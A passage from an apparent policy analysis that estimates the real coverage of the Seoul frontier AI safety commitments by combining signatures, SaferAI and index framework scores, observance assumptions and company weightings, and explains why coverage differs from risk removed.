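| Meta | 1 | 0.21 | 0.39 | C- | 0.425 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.16 | 0.30 | D | 0.250 |
| Z.ai | 1 | 0 | 0 | D- | 0 (no framework) |
| Mistral | 1 | 0 | 0 | F | 0 (no framework) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | – | – | D- | – |
| DeepSeek | 0 | – | – | F | – |
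| **Total** | 7 | 1.24 | 2.30 | | 2.425 |
| **Total ÷ 9** | 78% | 14% | 26% | | 27% |

Counting only the signatories that published a framework lowers coverage from 78% to 56%, as before. Applying the strength scores lowers it further, to 14% on SaferAI's scale, 26% relative to the peer ceiling, and 27% on the index's grades.

Future of Life Institute reviewers gave Z.ai a D- even though it had no framework to grade. Counting that grade would make the last figure 29%.

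On SaferAI's scale, the nine developers are equivalent to 1.24 companies with ideal frameworks, and an average signature is worth 18% of a full one. The figures of 14% and 26% use the same judgements of the same texts and differ only in what counts as full marks. An assessor can defend either standard but has to state which one they used, because the higher figure is almost twice the lower.

The near-match between 26% and 27% is a coincidence. The two ratings cover different versions of some frameworks, including Anthropic's and Meta's, so changes in the documents could explain part of the gap between 14% and 27%.

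Most of the gap probably comes from the scales, though. Both raters assessed the same OpenAI document, yet its index grade is worth 1.7 times its SaferAI score. For all five frameworks together, the ratio is about 2.

### The 20 Seoul signatories

A list of signatories has a nominal coverage of 100%, because everyone on it signed. The calculation can still be useful, since it shows how much commitment the 20 signatures contain. METR counted 12 published frameworks among them, or 60%. SaferAI's scores for the 12 are:

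34 + 33 + 24 + 21 + 20 + 18 + 18 + 16 + 16 + 11 + 10 + 8 = 229

If the eight signatories with no framework or an unrated one are scored as zero, the 20 signatures count as about 2.3 full-strength signatures, or 11% of the total. Measured against the peer ceiling, they count as 4.2, or 21%.

The total doesn't depend much on any one company. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, so an assessor might leave G42 out. The total would then be 2.05 out of 19, which is still 11%. Anthropic and OpenAI together account for 29% of the total. If IBM's and Samsung's documents were counted as frameworks and each given the median company's score, the total would rise to 2.65, or 13%.

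### Adding observance

The estimates so far assume that companies do everything they promise. No rating measures whether companies follow their safety frameworks, so the only option is to use a score made for another purpose and test how much it changes the estimates. The White House scores are the most detailed candidate. They concern an earlier pledge, but much of that pledge reappears in the Seoul text.

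A company can miss an indicator because it did nothing or because it published nothing, and xAI has no score at all. There are two extreme ways to treat the gaps:

- **Low assumption.** Missing evidence means a broken promise. Anthropic's observance is 0.80, OpenAI's 0.83, Google DeepMind's 0.77 (using Google's score), Meta's 0.67 and xAI's zero.
- **High assumption.** Missing evidence means a promise kept in private, so everyone's observance is 1.

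With SaferAI's strength scores, the low assumption gives the nine developers:

(0.34 × 0.80 + 0.33 × 0.83 + 0.20 × 0.77 + 0.21 × 0.67 + 0.16 × 0) / 9 = 9%

The high assumption leaves the earlier 14% unchanged. On the index's grades, the range is 19% to 27%.

Neither end of the range is likely to be true. It is hard to believe that xAI keeps none of its promises, or that every company has a secret programme for every indicator it missed. True coverage could still be lower than the low assumption implies, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step and their evidence is now almost two years old.

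One could also use the index's grades for Risk Assessment, which are based on the tests a company has run. Dividing those grades by 4.0 gives 0.575 for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 0.325 for Meta and 0.175 for xAI. Adjusted coverage on SaferAI's scale then falls to 7%. This method has the advantage of including xAI, but it treats another set of letter grades as shares and penalizes companies for not running tests they never promised to run.

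The range is wider for the 20 Seoul signatories, from 1.2 full-strength signatures (6%) under the low assumption to 2.3 (11%) under the high one. More than half of that gap comes from xAI, G42, Magic and Naver, which published frameworks but never joined the White House commitments. Scoring those four companies would narrow the range more than resolving every missing indicator for the other eight.

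Even a serious, proven breach by a leading company would change these totals only slightly. If a court or regulator upheld the complaints against OpenAI, and an assessor cut its observance from 0.83 to 0.5, coverage in the low estimate for the nine developers would fall from 9.3% to 8.1%. This is a good reason to report breaches next to the total as well as within it.

### Unequal weights

Equal weights give Mistral the same importance as OpenAI. An assessor may want to weight companies by computing power, users or revenue instead. The weights here are invented and describe an industry that a few large developers dominate: 30% for OpenAI, 25% for Google DeepMind, 15% for Anthropic, 10% for Meta, 6% for xAI, 5% each for Alibaba and DeepSeek, and 2% each for Z.ai and Mistral.

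| Measure | Equal weights | Illustrative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in Seoul | 78% | 90% |
| Signed and published a framework | 56% | 86% |
| SaferAI scores, low to high observance | 9–14% | 18–23% |
| SaferAI scores ÷ 54%, low to high observance | 17–26% | 33–43% |
| Index grades ÷ 4.0, low to high observance | 19–27% | 35–46% |

Every figure rises, because the companies with the most weight signed and have better frameworks than average. Nominal coverage rises by 12 points. Adjusted coverage on SaferAI's scale rises by about nine points, a much larger proportional increase. Individual failures also matter more. Cutting OpenAI's observance to 0.5 would now lower the bottom estimate from 17.6% to 14.3%.

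Different weights could instead lower the result. Alibaba and DeepSeek release models that anyone can download, and an assessor who weighted companies by downloads might give those two half of the total weight. If the other seven shared the remaining half equally, nominal coverage would be 50% and adjusted coverage on SaferAI's scale would be at most 9%.

Adjusted coverage is a weighted average of the companies' scores, so no set of weights can raise it above the highest score. On SaferAI's scale, that is Anthropic's 34%, which adjusted coverage would reach if an assessor gave Anthropic all the weight.

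### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time from a middle estimate shows how much each input affects the result. The middle estimate is 11.6%. It uses the nine developers, equal weights and SaferAI's published scores, counts each missing point for observance as half a point, and gives xAI 0.5.

| What changes | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Strength scale: SaferAI, SaferAI ÷ 54%, or index grades ÷ 4.0 | 11.6% | 22.8% |
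| Weights: equal or illustrative | 11.6% | 20.3% |
| Which promises the companies broke: the strongest or the weakest | 6.8% | 13.8% |
| Missing evidence on observance: all broken or all kept | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Companies included: without DeepSeek, or with Microsoft and Amazon added | 11.6% | 13.0% |

The choice of strength scale affects adjusted coverage most and can almost double it. Most of that effect comes from what counts as full marks. The weights have the next largest effect, though its size depends on which weights an assessor picks.

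The third row uses the limits from the clause-level calculation. It covers a wider range than the fourth, so not knowing which promises a company broke creates more uncertainty than not knowing how many. A researcher with limited time might therefore do better to check the few strongest clauses in each framework than to look for evidence on every clause.

The choice of companies has little effect on the adjusted figure but can noticeably change the nominal one. Without DeepSeek, nominal coverage is 88%. Keeping DeepSeek and adding Microsoft and Amazon, two Seoul signatories that the index doesn't grade, gives 82%.

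The choice of formula can change the estimate more than any of the inputs. Replacing the product with the geometric mean raises the middle estimate from 11.6% to 24.7%, so anyone comparing two published estimates should check whether they use the same formula before looking for differences between the companies.

When these inputs vary together, the adjusted figures for the nine developers in the tables above range from 6.8% (equal weights, SaferAI's scale and the strongest promises broken) to 46% (the illustrative weights, the index's grades and every promise kept). An honest summary would give this range and the choices behind each end. It could also point out that adjusted coverage is not much more than half of nominal coverage, and usually far less, on every scale and with both sets of weights.

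### Coverage is not a percentage of risk removed

An adjusted coverage of 14% does not mean that voluntary commitments have removed 14% of the risk from AI. The share of risk removed has a formula of its own:

Share of risk removed = Σ*re* / Σ*r*

Here *r* is the harm expected from a developer if it had no commitments, and *e* is the fraction of that harm its commitments prevent. The formula resembles adjusted coverage but equals it only if each developer's weight is proportional to *r* and the strength of its commitments times their observance equals *e*. Nobody has measured *r* or *e*.

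The choice of weights alone can make adjusted coverage very different from the reduction in expected harm. Suppose that one of nine developers would cause 80% of the expected harm and each of the others 2.5%. If those eight adopt perfect frameworks, follow them fully and prevent all the harm they would have caused, adjusted coverage with equal weights is 89%, but expected harm falls by only 20%. If only the ninth developer does so, coverage is 11% and expected harm falls by 80%.

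Weighting by computing power might reduce this error, since the most dangerous capabilities have usually appeared first in models that took a lot of computing power to train. Some error would remain, because a company with modest resources can release a capable model without safeguards and can't take it back once people have downloaded it.

The same coverage could also reduce one type of risk substantially and another hardly at all. If five equally capable models could each help someone make a biological weapon and four refuse, coverage is 80%. But a determined person will use the fifth, so the risk of misuse falls only to the extent that the fifth is harder to find or use. For loss of control, each developer adds its own chance of an accident. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one accident is 4.9%. Perfect safeguards at four of them cut it to 1%,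 a reduction of about 80%.

The link between a framework's score and its effect is also uncertain, because half of the safeguards may not give half of the protection. For example, a company that encrypts its model weights but lets any employee copy them has taken one of two sensible precautions but may have prevented very few thefts. Stelling and colleagues suggest that bringing the median company up to the peer ceiling could make AI substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks go with lower risk.

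This affects how to read a change in the total. With equal weights, each of the following would raise the nine developers' coverage by two points on SaferAI's scale, assuming full observance:

- Anthropic strengthens its framework from 34% to 52%.
- Mistral publishes a framework as strong as the median one, at 18%.
- Alibaba signs the Seoul commitments and publishes a framework of that same strength.

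Only the third would change nominal coverage, raising it to 89%. Determining which would do the most for safety would require knowing how dangerous each company's next models will be and what each company would do differently because of the new text.
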